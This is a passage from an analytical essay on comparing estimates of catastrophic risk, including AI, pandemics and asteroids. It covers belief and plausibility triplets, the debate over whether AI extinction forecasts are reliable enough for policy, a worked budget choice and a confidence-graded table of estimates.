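The categories and criteria also changed between the two papers, which accounts for some of this. The 2020 paper, for instance, grouped simple models with extrapolation, and other weighting schemes with the Classical Model. Even so, readers learn little from a bare "high" or "low" unless the grader gives reasons.

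A method's grade can also be wrong for a particular estimate made with it. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. An estimate's purpose also matters. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war, left some crises out of his count so as not to seem alarmist. His figure may have been suitable for winning agreement, but a ranking that uses it should include that caveat.

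### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Each expert divides a total of 1 among three parts: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). **Belief** is C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. **Plausibility** is 1 − N, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

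Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star, and plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could all have stars too. He calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which gives 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

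Two experts can therefore give the same probability and mean quite different things:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant and puts the chance of no catastrophe at 75%. The second has almost no evidence either way. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration put the risk from AI at 25%, but nobody asked its members which of these positions their figure reflected. Lohn shows that they and the sceptics, whose figure was 250 times lower, could have had the same degree of belief in a catastrophe and differed only in how strong they thought the case against it was.

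The second expert's 25% is very fragile, which a reader who saw only that figure would not know. It depends on the assumption that everything she doesn't know would divide in the same proportions as the tiny amount she does. Raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 would lift her probability to 40%, and splitting her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%.

Combining experts raises further difficulties. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and shows how much depends on what the remainder means:

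| The remaining 85% and 80% | Combining rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's discards it and scales up the rest. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who have read the same arguments about AI do not. Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling for experts who have the same evidence.

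He concedes that having several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. He also admits that experts asked for belief and plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and may do it less accurately because they have had less practice with these measures. The triplets seem useful for his main aim, which is clearer communication, but they are poor for ranking hazards because plausibility is close to 100% for any hazard about which little is known.

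### Whether the AI figures belong in policy

Some critics think that no amount of labelling is enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction by AI, though they accept such forecasting as an academic exercise.

They start from a principle of legitimacy, that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it. Their main example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which would burden particular companies and researchers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

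One way to support a probability estimate is to point to past cases, as a car insurer does. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right, and few people who give estimates would dispute it.

Another is to use a **tested theory**. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, because physics links an object's size to how often it hits and how much dust it would throw up. Nothing similar exists for AI. They slightly overstate the case for asteroids, since the step from dust to deaths is weak, but asteroid estimates still have a tested theory behind them in a way that AI estimates don't.

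The remaining basis for an estimate is **the forecaster's own judgment**, backed by a record of accuracy. The XPT's AI experts differed widely, with the middle half of their answers on extinction running from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million questions using the log score and around a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

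The conclusion is too strong because the enormous numbers come from the choice of questions. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so the other ninety-nine add only noise. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about unrelated events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the better one would have a 95% chance of the higher log score after about 500 questions. Lee and colleagues showed this habit in language models using simulated cities. Nobody has shown that skill at such questions carries over to forecasting extinction by AI, so a weaker form of this part of the argument still holds.

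Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. Both points are plausible. They also argue that the log score pushes an unsure forecaster towards the top of her range, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. But the log score is proper, so she still gets her best expected score by reporting her average over that range.

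They conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development based on these numbers. They do think forecasts of nearer-term developments, such as AI's economic effects, can be useful.

The usual reply is that **a decision implies a probability even if nobody writes one down**. A government that refuses to pay for a precaution is acting as though the risk were too small to justify it. Beard and colleagues similarly say that setting priorities between risks requires quantifying them. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that an uncertain risk could turn out to be high, and that a policy should do well in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom.

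That answer is somewhat persuasive for restrictions, although governments sometimes restrict things without an agreed probability. In 2014 the United States paused funding for some of the influenza experiments on which the published estimates differ so widely. Officials could at least point to recorded laboratory accidents and explain how one might start a pandemic. That is closer to the public justification Narayanan and Kapoor want than a survey median would be. The burden-of-proof answer doesn't work for budgets, however, because the money will be spent on something, and leaving AI out is also a choice.

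### A choice between two programmes

Suppose a ministry can fund one of two programmes. The first improves disease surveillance and vaccine production, and officials expect it to remove 1% of the risk of a pandemic catastrophe by 2100. The second pays for testing and controlling advanced AI, and they expect it to remove 0.2% of the risk of an AI catastrophe (both percentages are invented). The benefit of each programme is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the percentage removed.

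The XPT superforecasters' medians for natural and engineered pandemics add up to 1.8%, so the pandemic programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.018 percentage points. The AI programme does as well only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is at least 0.018% × 500, or 9%. The pandemic programme is about four times as effective if that probability is 2.13%, as the superforecasters estimate, but the AI programme is a third more effective if it is 12%, as the AI experts estimate.

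Narayanan and Kapoor would tell the ministry to look for spending that helps either way. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a candidate, because it makes an engineered pandemic less likely whether or not AI helped to design the germ. If such an option does as much good for the money, the ministry should take it and needn't argue about AI. If no such option exists and officials choose the pandemic programme because they distrust the AI figures, they should acknowledge that they are in effect betting, perhaps rightly, that the probability is below 9%.

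The reply is weaker than it sounds, because the ministry only needs to judge whether the probability for AI is above or below 9%, not estimate it exactly. The 9% threshold also depends on how well the programmes work. If the AI programme also removed one hundredth of its risk, the threshold would fall to 1.8%, and both groups' figures would favour AI. An outsider can't infer from the budget how likely officials think an AI catastrophe is, since they may doubt that the programme would achieve anything.

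Splitting the budget makes the choice less sensitive to the disputed probability of an AI catastrophe. If half the budget buys 70% of a programme's benefit, an even split beats funding either programme alone whenever that probability is between about 4% and 21%. Lohn's triplets are also useful for this decision. Both experts who say 25% would favour the AI programme, but the second has so little evidence that the ministry might do better to pay for some research first.

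Another reader, commenting on the essay, warns about which risk to put into such a calculation. If engineers were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be almost zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would bring the danger back, so a low probability that assumes a precaution is not a reason to drop that precaution. For AI, the risk with precautions is harder to separate from the risk without them, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

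### A checklist and a model table

These questions are a quick test of any published comparison:

1. Do all the figures describe the same event over the same years, and do they count delayed deaths in the same way?
2. How far below recorded experience does each estimate go, and what fills the gap?
3. Did the same people answer for every hazard, in the same answer format?
4. How did those people do on questions with known answers, compared with a simple trend?
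5. Does each range cover missing causes and shared mistakes, or only the spread of the answers?
6. Would another pooling rule change the order of the hazards?
7. Can an outsider trace each number back to its evidence, and has anyone tried?
8. Are the ranges in the headline and the summary as wide as those in the full report?
9. Would any value within the range change the decision?

The table below shows how a report might present some of the published figures, all for the period up to 2100. The confidence grades are illustrative and, like the IPCC's, combine the amount of evidence with the level of agreement about it. The first two rows cover physical events rather than deaths, so they can't be meaningfully ranked against the other rows.

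| Event | Period | Estimate | Source of the number | Range | Sensitivity to pooling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object over 1 km hits the Earth | To 2100 | about 1 in 150,000 | Surveys of orbits | Not given | No panel | High |
| Eruption of magnitude 8 or more | To 2100 | 0.46% | Geological record and a fitted curve | 0.16% to 1.5% | No panel | Medium |
| Natural epidemic kills over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 1% | 72 past epidemics; the superforecasters' median agrees | 0.2% to 2%, more if the curve is wrong | No panel for the record; median only for the survey | Low |
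| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | To 2100 | 0.8% | Superforecasters, in a single sitting | Median only | Median only | Very low |
| AI kills over 10% | To 2100 | 2.13% or 12% | Superforecasters or AI experts, after months of debate | The two medians differ about sixfold | Medians only | Very low |
| Extinction by AI | To 2100 | 1% | Median of the whole XPT panel | 95th percentile of yearly rates 489,000 times the 5th | 0.4% to 9% | Very low |
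| Extinction by natural causes other than pathogens | To 2100 | 0.005% | Median of the whole XPT panel | 95th percentile of yearly rates 66,500 times the 5th | 0.004% to 0.7%; the top figure conflicts with humanity's survival record | Low |
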